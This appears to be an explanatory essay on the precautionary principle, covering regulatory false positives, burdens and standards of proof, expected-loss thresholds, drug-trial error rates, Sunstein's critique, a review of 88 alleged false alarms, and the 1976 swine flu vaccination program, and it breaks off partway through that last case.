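# False positives in precautionary regulation and the reversal of the burden of proof

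## Precaution, the two kinds of regulatory error, and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before a danger is scientifically established. Sweden and West Germany wrote early versions into their environmental law around 1970, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, and the principle entered international agreements in the 1990s. Governments have since extended it to public health and consumer safety. Because regulators act before the evidence is complete, some restrictions predictably turn out to have guarded against nothing. Many advocates, though not all, add that whoever wants to do something risky should have to prove it safe.

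### A disputed wood preservative

Suppose a company wants to sell a new wood preservative for jetties and garden fences. Rain washes traces of it into rivers. One laboratory found deformed tadpoles at doses that might occur in a river. A second laboratory repeated the experiment and found nothing unusual. A regulator has to decide whether the company may sell it.

The tadpole result, if it holds up, reveals a hazard, meaning a source of potential harm. The risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is, which here means how much preservative reaches the water and what lives there. If scientists understood these factors well, the regulator could manage the risk in the ordinary way, which lawyers call prevention. Precaution is for cases where they don't. The OECD concedes that the line between the two is hard to draw, since some doubt always remains.

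The regulator can restrict the preservative or permit it, and the preservative is either dangerous or harmless. That gives four outcomes:

| | Preservative is dangerous | Preservative is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator restricts** | Correct restriction | Regulatory false positive |
| **Regulator permits** | Regulatory false negative | Correct permission |

A regulatory false positive is a restriction or other official measure against a risk that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not exist. A regulatory false negative is a failure to act against a risk that later proves real. Usage varies a little. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that people who warn about false positives often include the over-regulation of minor risks, which is a complaint about proportionality. The European Environment Agency, which published their chapter,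 counts as false negatives only cases where nobody took preventive action despite early warnings.

Both mistakes can hurt people. If the regulator wrongly permits the preservative, frogs die, and people who drink from the river may be harmed too. If the regulator wrongly restricts it, the company loses sales, and jetty owners may keep using an older preservative that is worse. A danger that a measure creates or leaves in place while reducing another is called a countervailing risk. Waiting a year for a third laboratory's results doesn't avoid the choice, because the preservative is either on sale or off sale during that year, and the delay therefore still falls in one row of the table or the other. Waiting can still be worthwhile, and the value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

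Regulators can't know when they make a decision whether it is an error, and sometimes nobody finds out later either. A ban also removes some of the evidence. If a fence treatment is banned, for example, biologists can't survey the frogs downstream of treated fences to see whether it harms them. An alleged false positive therefore needs checking before it counts as one, and a review of 88 such allegations left some of them undecided.

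People in this debate constantly confuse the share of restrictions that prove unnecessary with the share of harmless products that are restricted. Suppose the regulator handles 100 products like the preservative, of which 10 are dangerous, and restricts 8 of the dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. Then 18 of its 26 restrictions, or 69 percent, are unnecessary, but it has restricted only 18 of the 90 harmless products, or 20 percent. A critic can quote the first figure and a defender the second from the same record. The first figure also depends on how many of the products are dangerous. If 50 of the 100 were dangerous and the regulator still restricted 80 percent of the dangerous products and 20 percent of the harmless ones, it would make 40 correct restrictions and 10 unnecessary ones. The share of unnecessary restrictions would fall to 20 percent even though the regulator's judgment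 had not improved.

### Unnecessary and unjustified

A measure is unnecessary if the risk turns out not to be real, and unjustified if the evidence available at the time did not support it. A measure can be one without the other. If the regulator restricts the preservative because of the first tadpole study, which was careful and came from a good laboratory, and ten years of further research then clears the chemical completely, the restriction was unnecessary. It may still have been the right decision, just as it is right to evacuate a building over a credible bomb threat even when there is no bomb. If the regulator instead bans the preservative with no studies or other evidence of harm, and it later turns out to deform frogs, the ban was necessary but unjustified.

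So a tally of unnecessary measures, however long, can't show that officials were wrong to take them without an account of what they knew. Precaution also requires some evidence of risk. The OECD repeats a UNESCO ethics commission's list of common elements, under which the precautionary principle does not apply to hypothetical effects or imaginary risks and requires some scientific examination. A concern based only on the smell of the preservative would not meet that requirement, though one disputed experiment probably would.

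### Three versions of the principle

Scholars have counted at least 19 versions. Three of them give most of the range.

The version of the precautionary principle that governments cite most is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty must not be a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. A regulator may therefore no longer answer the tadpole study with "let's wait until we're sure", though she may still answer that a few deformed tadpoles are not serious damage, or that a ban would cost far more than the damage it would prevent. The principle does not require her to restrict anything, and it contains no rule about who has to prove what.

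Ten years earlier the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) had gone further. Under the relevant clause, activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature" must first undergo an exhaustive examination. Their proponents must then demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and where the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood", the activity should not proceed. The last requirement, if quoted alone, is a rule about what to do in doubt and does not mention proof. The second does concern proof, but the company has to demonstrate only a favorable balance, so a somewhat harmful preservative could pass if it saved enough jetties. These two requirements can conflict. A company might show a large net benefit on everything known so far and still have to stop because biologists do not fully understand the effect on frogs, a gap that exists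 for many other substances too. The clause is milder in when it applies, since someone must first decide that a significant risk is likely, and two laboratories that disagree may not establish that.

The third version came from a meeting of 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators at the Wingspread conference center in Wisconsin. The meeting's statement, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures when any activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity "rather than the public".

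Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, point out that the Wingspread group dropped the Rio condition about how bad the harm must be. The group also replaced Rio's ban on using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay with a duty to act. It did not settle what the proponent has to prove. In the announcement that accompanied the group's statement, those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998), a fact sheet published by the same organization two months later, would instead require proponents to show that a technology "was safe or necessary" and that no better alternative existed. A preservative that harms frogs a little but is the only thing keeping a ferry pier standing would fail the first test and might well pass the second.

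Of the three versions, the Rio version has no rule of proof, the 1982 Charter has one about net benefit, and the Wingspread version has one but does not specify what must be proved. The European Commission's 2000 Communication on the principle, also much cited, does not necessarily place the burden on the proponent.

Garnett and Parsons arrange such versions on a scale from weak to strong. At the weak end, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the middle, it justifies action. At the strong end, it justifies shifting the burden and standard of proof. They warn that a single scale risks oversimplifying, and this warning deserves more weight than it usually gets. The strong end combines a willingness to act on thin evidence, a preference for bans and a reversal of the burden of proof, as if accepting the first meant accepting the other two. Critics also rely on this combination. In *Philosophy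 and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes their standard charge as a dilemma: the principle is vacuous on the weak reading and irrational on the strong one. If the three parts can be accepted separately, there is a good deal of room for positions between those readings.

### Three parts of a burden of proof

The term "burden of proof" covers three things. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to do the studies and supply the data. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question open. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden.

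Go back to the preservative and suppose that all the studies, whoever pays for them, leave the evidence exactly balanced. To begin with, an agency has to do the research and may restrict the product only if it shows that danger is more likely than not. The law can then change one part at a time:

| What the law changes | Who does the studies | What has to be shown | Result on balanced evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
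| Nothing | Agency | Agency must show danger is more likely than not | On sale |
| Production only | Company | Agency must show danger is more likely than not | On sale |
| Persuasion only | Agency | Company must show harmlessness is more likely than not | Off sale |
| Standard only | Agency | Agency must show reasonable grounds for concern | Off sale |
| Production and persuasion | Company | Company must show harmlessness is more likely than not | Off sale |

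The last row is a full reversal, in which the company carries both burdens and the preservative stays forbidden while its safety is in doubt. The company might submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

Existing laws have made each of these changes on its own. A 1989 Massachusetts statute, which Raffensperger and colleagues present as a model of precaution, requires firms that use certain quantities of about 900 industrial chemicals to study ways to use less and the available alternatives. A firm doesn't have to adopt any particular option, and it loses nothing if its analysis is inconclusive.

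The burden of persuasion determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the US Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), one of the claimants was Andrew Ondecko, a miner of 31 years who sought benefits for black lung disease. An administrative judge found the two sides' medical evidence equally convincing and, without requiring further tests, decided for Ondecko under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which favored the claimant in a tie. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three, holding that federal law gives the burden of persuasion to "the proponent of a rule or order" unless a statute provides otherwise. Under this default, the burden does not always fall on the proponent of the regulated activity, since an agency bears it when seeking an order to take a preservative off the market,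 while a company bears it when it needs a license before it can sell.

The standard of proof can also change while the burden stays where it is. In the US Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), grocery sales representatives had sued for overtime pay, and their employer had to prove they were exempt. Lower courts had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence. The justices unanimously reduced that to the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, and left the burden on the employer. In the environmental field, Sweden's 1969 act eased the standard for the authorities instead. As the OECD summarizes it, they did not have to show that a harmful effect would occur, and a risk that was not too remote was enough for a ban.

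Judges consider both kinds of error when they set standards of proof. In *Addington v. Texas*, a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, Chief Justice Burger (1979) wrote that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. In a dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society bears nearly all of it and accepts that some guilty people will go free. The Court chose an intermediate standard for commitment, partly because psychiatry is so uncertain that a state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, and people who badly needed treatment would then go without it. Similarly, a law that required a company to exclude every doubt about its product's effects on frogs over the next century would in effect ban the product.

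### Where the two ideas meet

Someone who thinks a missed danger is usually worse than a needless restriction will accept some false positives. That does not commit them to making proponents prove safety, judging only by the wording of the Rio principle and the Swedish act. Both allow restrictions that may turn out to be unnecessary, and neither makes the company prove anything.

Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the preservative is dangerous. If the agency may restrict the preservative once it shows that *p* is at least 0.2, the company avoids restriction only when *p* is below 0.2. This is the same as requiring the company to show, with more than 80 percent probability, that the product is harmless. In general, a rule requiring the agency to show danger with probability at least *t* restricts exactly the same products as a rule requiring the company to show harmlessness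 with probability above 1 − *t*. A low enough standard for the agency therefore shifts the burden of persuasion to the company in effect, even if the statute still assigns it to the agency.

The equivalence holds only when there is evidence to weigh. If no laboratory has studied the tadpoles, the preservative stays on sale when the agency must show harm, but not under a full reversal, when the company must show safety. Such gaps in the evidence were normal in the late 1990s. Raffensperger and colleagues cite a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, which found that 71 percent of some 3,000 high-priority industrial chemicals lacked even minimal screening data. A low standard of proof does very little about untested chemicals. Requiring companies to test them would address this, and is a smaller step than ruling against a company whenever the tests leave a doubt.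 Whether the reasons for tolerating false positives ever justify the larger step depends on how bad the missed dangers are and whether a company could actually show that a chemical is safe.

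## How much evidence of danger should justify a restriction

How bad a missed danger would be also determines how much evidence a regulator should want before restricting something. Let *p* be the probability that the wood preservative is dangerous. Let *H* be the loss from permitting it if it is dangerous, and *C* the loss from restricting it if it is harmless, each compared with the right decision. Permitting the preservative has an expected cost of *pH*, because the loss *H* occurs with probability *p*. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. So restriction is the cheaper choice when

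*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

and adding *pC* to both sides and dividing by *C* + *H* gives

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The probability of danger needed to justify a restriction depends only on the ratio of the loss from a missed danger (*H*) to the loss from a needless restriction (*C*). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, the "more likely than not" standard of the civil courts. If *H* is nine times *C*, the regulator should restrict anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If *H* is 999 times *C*, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent.

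The economist Talbot Page applied this reasoning to chemicals in *A Generic View of Toxic Chemicals and Similar Risks* (1978). Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, quotes his central claim that wrongly accepting a chemical as benign leads to a catastrophe that more than cancels its modest benefits, while wrongly accepting it as catastrophic loses only those benefits. Page thought regulators should balance the two errors, and that this was clearly better than trying to avoid only one. According to the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, he listed four things a regulator would need to know, namely the loss from each error and the probability of each.

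Page knew that the probabilities would be hard to get, so he proposed as a rule of thumb that "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety should be enough to justify a restriction when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit. Criminal courts acquit on a reasonable doubt about guilt, so this amounts to giving the public the protection that a defendant gets. The rule suits food colorings and fluorocarbon propellants, which people can easily do without or replace, but it suits a drug for a fatal disease much less well. In a later article, *On the meaning of the preponderance test in judicial regulation*, Page (1983) disputed the legal scholar Richard Posner's view that the two kinds of judicial error are equally harmful. If one is worse than the other, a court that always requires "more likely than not" is using the wrong threshold for many chemicals.

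### Why nine restrictions in ten can prove unnecessary

Suppose an agency must decide whether to restrict 100 chemicals, each with an 11 percent chance of being dangerous, and that *C* = 1 and *H* = 9. About 11 of the chemicals will be dangerous. If the agency permits all 100, the loss is 11 × 9 = 99. If it restricts all 100, the loss is 89 × 1 = 89. It should therefore restrict them all, even though 89 of the restrictions will prove unnecessary. Each of those 89 was justified because nobody could tell the safe chemicals from the dangerous ones. For chemicals exactly at the 10 percent threshold, nine in ten restrictions will prove unnecessary, and at the 0.1 percent threshold, 999 in 1,000 will.

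A high share of unnecessary restrictions doesn't by itself show that an agency is too cautious. A critic who points out that 60 percent of an agency's restrictions guarded against nothing must also compare the loss from restricting a safe chemical with the loss from leaving a dangerous one on sale. The share is still useful evidence. When *H* is nine times *C*, an agency that estimates *p* accurately should find that fewer than nine in ten of its restrictions were unnecessary, because many chemicals will be well above the threshold. If the figure over many decisions were 97 percent, the agency would be either restricting below the threshold or overestimating the danger. A low share isn't always a good sign, since an agency can achieve one by leaving on sale every chemical with a 20 or 30 percent chance of being dangerous.

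### Better evidence and stricter standards

The agency imagined earlier restricted 8 of its 10 dangerous products and 18 of its 90 harmless ones. Critics of its 18 mistakes might ask it to demand stronger evidence of danger before it acts. They might instead ask for better tests. With invented but reasonable numbers for each reform, and *H* still nine times *C*, the results are very different:

| Agency's practice | Dangerous products permitted | Harmless products restricted | Total loss |
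|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Restrict everything | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Present tests, present standard | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Present tests, stricter standard | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Better tests | 1 | 9 | 18 |

The stricter standard removes 13 needless restrictions but adds 3 missed dangers. That is a bad exchange with the weights given to each error here, though it would be a good one if the two errors were equally harmful. Better tests reduce both errors, so they help whatever the weights. *Regulating Toxic Substances*, a 1993 review of work by Carl Cranor, describes how scientists by professional habit accept more missed dangers to avoid false positives. They call a substance toxic only when the chance of a false positive is slight, because other researchers will build on the finding. That rule is sensible for a journal, but a regulator who follows it will leave more carcinogens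 on the market.

Better tests are often hard to get. *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Page, 1981) treats low statistical power (a poor chance of detecting a real effect) as typical of toxicity testing. Suppose a chemical has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test detects only 30 percent of dangerous chemicals and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless ones. A clean result then lowers the chance that the chemical is dangerous only to about 7.6 percent.

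### Drug trials for deadly and milder diseases

Drug approval is one of the few fields where researchers have estimated the losses from both kinds of error and calculated the best threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a new drug off the market until trials support it. In regulatory terms, refusing a good drug is a false positive and approving a bad one is a false negative. Statisticians use the labels the other way round because trials test for a benefit, so a useless drug that passes is a false positive. The terms "wrongful refusal" and "wrongful approval" avoid this confusion.

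Drug trials conventionally allow a useless drug at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls the conventional error rates arbitrary because they don't account for the consequences of each error. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the rate that would minimize expected harm to patients. An earlier version of the study, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), describes the method in detail.

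In the model, a trial gives half the participants the drug and the rest a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works, with an effect one-eighth of the standard deviation in patients' responses, or does nothing for the disease and has side effects. Each possibility has a 50 percent probability before the trial. The model adds up the expected losses for every combination of trial size and pass mark, and the best design has the smallest total.

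The losses include only harm to health, not money. Wrongly approving a drug exposes every patient with the disease to side effects, and wrongly rejecting one leaves them all sick. The trial also does harm. If the drug is useless, the participants who take it suffer side effects for nothing, and if it works, each extra participant delays its release to everyone.

To put both errors on one scale, Montazerhodjat and Lo used American data for 2010 on deaths and disability. They defined the severity of a disease as

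(deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

where a year lived with disability counts for more the worse the condition is. A severity of 0 means no loss of health, and 1 means that everyone affected dies. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, partly because prostate cancer already has good treatments. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which the model uses as the side effects of every drug.

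Those figures fit straight into the threshold formula, with wrongful refusal as *C* and wrongful approval as *H*. For pancreatic cancer the threshold is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), so the regulator should refuse a drug only if it is more than 91 percent likely to be useless. For prostate cancer she should refuse it at about 42 percent. The model turns these thresholds into pass marks for trials:

| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients in each half of the trial | Best chance of passing for a useless drug |
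|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Cardiomyopathy | 0.17 | 1,853 | 4.9% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues give optimal false positive rates of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, the conventional 2.5 percent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five: diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease the usual trial designs would suit. It would be milder than the side effects of treatment,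 with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, and would have only about 15,000 to 25,000 patients.

The 27.9 percent is the chance that a useless drug passes, not the share of approved drugs that are useless. If a drug is as likely to work as not, as the model assumes, and a working drug has a 98.8 percent chance of passing, about 22 percent of the approved drugs for pancreatic cancer would be useless.

The direction of these results is more believable than the exact percentages. Setting a pancreatic cancer drug's prior chance of working at 60 percent raises the best error rate from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so the result depends heavily on an assumed number. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on using such prior probabilities in trials, which describes them as pre-study information. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post by a co-author of a medical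 journal article on the guidance, prefers that description to "subjective belief". The model also counts the loss from refusing a working drug as the full severity of the disease, as though every working drug were a cure. A drug that gave pancreatic cancer patients a few more weeks would justify a much lower error rate than 27.9 percent.

A looser pass mark could also change which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and approval brings in $500 million. A company would then profit, on average, from testing a drug it knew to be useless if the drug had more than a 10 percent chance of passing. At 27.9 percent, companies would test many more useless drugs, and the 50 percent starting assumption would no longer hold. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore recommends an error rate of about a quarter of the trial's cost divided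 by the revenue. In this example that is 2.5 percent, the conventional figure, but the rate would be lower for a cheaper trial or a more lucrative drug.

### Visible and invisible victims

Officials may weigh the two losses differently than the public would. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, reporters can find the victims and blame the agency. If it refuses or delays a drug that would have saved people, hardly anyone connects their deaths with the decision. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from an American free-market foundation, says these people lie in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a research center with similar politics, also argues that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious.

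The effect on the threshold could be large. Suppose officials deciding on a pancreatic cancer drug feel only a tenth of the loss from a wrongful refusal. They will then treat *C* as 0.071 instead of 0.71 and refuse a drug that is 51 percent likely to be useless, when they should approve any drug whose chance of being useless is 91 percent or less.

The incentive to avoid blame is real, but it is weaker evidence of general overcaution than those who cite it suggest. FEE cites the drug-trial analysis in support, yet that analysis also found the usual error rate too lax for five common diseases, which fear of blame would not explain. Using one error rate for every disease explains both findings. Outside medicine, the people harmed by a restriction can be easier to identify than the people harmed by its absence. When an agency bans a wood preservative, the company and its workers know who hurt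 them, whereas someone who develops cancer thirty years after drinking river water contaminated with the preservative probably never learns why.

Who bears the loss also matters for fairness. Adelman quotes an argument that the industry should bear the uncertainty because a needless restriction costs it money, while a missed danger harms or kills bystanders. The formula leaves this out because it adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Page also thought that a complete account of unreasonable risk would have to include equity. But the argument works better for chemicals than for drugs, since refusing a good drug harms patients as well as the industry.

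### Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids everything

Page's rule of thumb works only if removing a suspect chemical creates no significant new danger. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that this is rarely so. He does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, only to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Restrictions also create possible risks, so a regulator who follows the strong version consistently can neither permit an activity nor restrict it. Sunstein therefore writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle leads "in no direction at all".

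Restrictions can create countervailing risks by taking away a benefit that protects health, as when long testing delays a useful drug, or by pushing people toward a dangerous substitute. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal, and the replacements for asbestos carry risks of their own. Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, gives the example of microbes released to clean up an oil spill. The microbes might spread out of control, but without them the oil stays, so a rule that favors the environment doesn't settle whether to release them.

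The third route is through people's incomes, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation causes one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million it costs. A proposal to cut the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year. On those estimates, it would have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year, while it might have saved as few as 6 lives or more than 100. The link between regulatory spending and deaths is disputed, and Sunstein doesn't commit himself to any of the figures. His argument needs only a possible link, because the strong version of the precautionary principle requires only a possibility of harm.

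Sunstein argues that people find the precautionary principle helpful for psychological reasons. They feel losses more than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and assume that nature is benign. As a result, they look at the risks of the new technology and overlook the risks of stopping it.

Defenders can reply by requiring more than a bare possibility of danger. Sunstein's version already includes a minimal plausibility condition. A stricter one, in the spirit of the UNESCO commission's exclusion of imaginary risks, would remove many conflicts, perhaps including the one over arsenic and incomes. It would not remove the conflict between nuclear power and coal, because the dangers of both are well supported.

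Proportionality, the principle that a measure should fit the risk, helps in more of these cases. The paralysis argument is most convincing when the only choices are a ban and free sale, but regulators can usually do something in between. The National Academies volume makes a related criticism of Page's analysis, in which a chemical either causes cancer or doesn't. Real chemicals differ in potency, and regulators often set exposure limits. A slightly wrong limit does little damage, because near the best limit the last bit of control costs about as much as it saves. The volume acknowledges that this may not hold for biotechnology or climate change.

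Milder measures also require less evidence, since a smaller *C* lowers the threshold. American chemicals law reflected this when Page was helping the Environmental Protection Agency interpret it. The agency could order tests if a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, but could regulate it only after finding that it "presents or will present" one.

A defender can also apply the principle to the precaution itself. If a plausible chance of serious harm is a reason to close nuclear plants, it is also a reason not to build the coal plants that would replace them. The principle therefore supports the closure only if there is a safer source of electricity. If every option carries a plausible chance of serious harm, the regulator has to compare how likely and how bad the dangers are. Sunstein accepts that such weighing is sensible, but says that it substantially changes the principle. He is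 right about the Wingspread statement, which makes no provision for risks created by the precaution, but the threshold formula requires weighing from the start.

The formula does need one correction. Suppose the restriction creates a countervailing loss *K* whether or not the preservative is dangerous, perhaps because jetty owners switch to something more toxic. Restricting now costs *K* more in both cases, and the threshold becomes

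*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *H*)

With *C* = 1, *H* = 9 and *K* = 4, the probability of danger needed to justify the restriction rises from 10 to 50 percent. If *K* is as large as *H*, no evidence of danger can justify it. An agency that overlooks the substitute can therefore be badly wrong even if it estimates everything about the preservative correctly.

### When the probability or the harm is unknown

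To use the formula, a regulator needs values for its inputs. Stone describes someone building a $200,000 house on a hillside where fires are common. Records of past fires show an expected loss of $200 a year, and the owner may sensibly pay $250 to be rid of the risk. The extra $50 reflects risk aversion, which the formula includes only if the regulator raises *H*. There are no such records for a genetically modified organism. Nobody can be sure of having listed all the possible outcomes, and experts may disagree about the probabilities and even about the worst case. Some evidence cannot be obtained at all. For example, no experiment can show in advance what a quadrupling of greenhouse gases would do.

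People who disagree only about *H* can reach opposite decisions. Two experts may agree that a product has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. One thinks a missed danger would be 9 times as bad as a needless restriction, so her threshold is 10 percent and she will permit the product. The other thinks it would be 999 times as bad, so his threshold is 0.1 percent and he will restrict it. The formula at least narrows their argument, since they need only settle whether *H* is more than 99 times *C*. It can't do this if they also disagree about *p*. It also ignores option value, because it assumes the decision is final.

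The problem is worst in what Page called "zero-infinity" dilemmas, where the probability is close to zero and the possible loss is almost unlimited. As *H* grows, the threshold shrinks toward zero, until any story about a catastrophe seems to justify a restriction. If someone can tell an equally catastrophic story about the restriction, *K* also grows without limit, and the paralysis Sunstein described returns. A minimum plausibility condition prevents this by excluding dangers without real evidence, but if regulators express it as a probability, it can also exclude dangers that warrant restriction. For example, a regulator who ignores every danger with a probability below 1 percent will ignore one with a probability of 0.5 percent, even if *H* is 999 times *C* and she should have restricted it.

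## How often precautionary measures have proved unnecessary

A regulator who weighs the two errors correctly will still impose some unnecessary restrictions, and the threshold formula limits how large a share of the total they should be. Comparing an agency with that limit requires a record of how its restrictions turned out, and hardly anyone has tried to compile one. The best-known attempt followed a European Environment Agency report, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which collected cases in which governments had ignored early signs of danger. Its editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved needless, but got none that they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for such cases themselves in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and Hansen and Tickner presented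 the results again in the agency's second volume in 2013.

### The 88 allegations

The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false positives. Most came from four works on false alarms, and one of those, a 1998 publication of the American Council on Science and Health, was a source for 28.

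A case counted as a genuine false positive only if officials had taken a measure such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research or putting a chemical on a list of concerns was not enough. Later evidence also had to show, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected risk did not exist. The UN's climate panel uses that phrase for confidence of 67 to 95 percent.

To judge the evidence, the researchers turned to reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then to reviews by national agencies, and only then to journal articles. Where expert panels disagreed, they usually rejected the allegation. They made an exception if most scientists in the field accepted some explanation for the disagreement. The 88 cases came out like this:

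| Verdict | Cases | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger still unsettled | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Acid rain, secondhand smoke and lung cancer |
| No regulation followed | 11 | 13% | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
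| False positive | 4 | 5% | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, corn blight |

Many of the allegations of unnecessary precaution were plainly wrong. Some concerned real hazards, such as global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. Two books had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal research program reported in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevations. Other allegations concerned false alarms that no regulator had acted on. When a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, some British parents stopped vaccinating their children, but health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

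Nitrites stop the growth of the bacteria that cause botulism, but in the body they can form compounds that cause cancer. American officials decided against a ban in the late 1970s and instead made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. The hazard was real and the measure was mild, though critics called the affair a great unfounded scare.

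### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976, a respiratory illness spread rapidly among recruits who had just returned from Christmas break to Fort Dix, a crowded army base in New Jersey. Many had that winter's ordinary flu. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports that three laboratories independently found a second virus, a swine flu. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. The swine flu hospitalized 12 soldiers and killed another, and blood tests later suggested that it had infected about 230 recruits. The last known patient entered the hospital on February 9, and nobody ever isolated the virus outside the base.

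Officials could not know in March that the outbreak was over. *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 history of the affair, quotes Walter Dowdle, an aide to David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Dowdle recalled that they couldn't say the virus would spread, but that it had clearly passed between people and almost nobody under 50 was immune. Several theories of the time pointed toward a pandemic. New strains seemed to appear late in one flu season and return in force the next. Some scientists thought pandemics came every eleven years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968, although that would have made the next one due in 1979. Others thought deadly strains came back after sixty or seventy years. Every new strain known at the time had caused a major epidemic.

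On March 10 the CDC's advisory committee recommended vaccinating the whole population. One member wanted to produce the vaccine but store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he thought one should be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. By some accounts, Sencer and a few members considered it during a break and decided distribution would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, clinics had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

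Production could not wait, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's ordinary supply. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that the industry normally slaughtered its roosters at that point and would then have been unable to make more vaccine for several months.

Sencer wrote in a memo to the health secretary that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". On the available figures, the program looked worth the money. It would cost about $135 million, while the pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar economic loss, the program would be worth funding if the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent. But Sencer's comparison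 of money with lives left out the possibility that the vaccine itself would make people ill.

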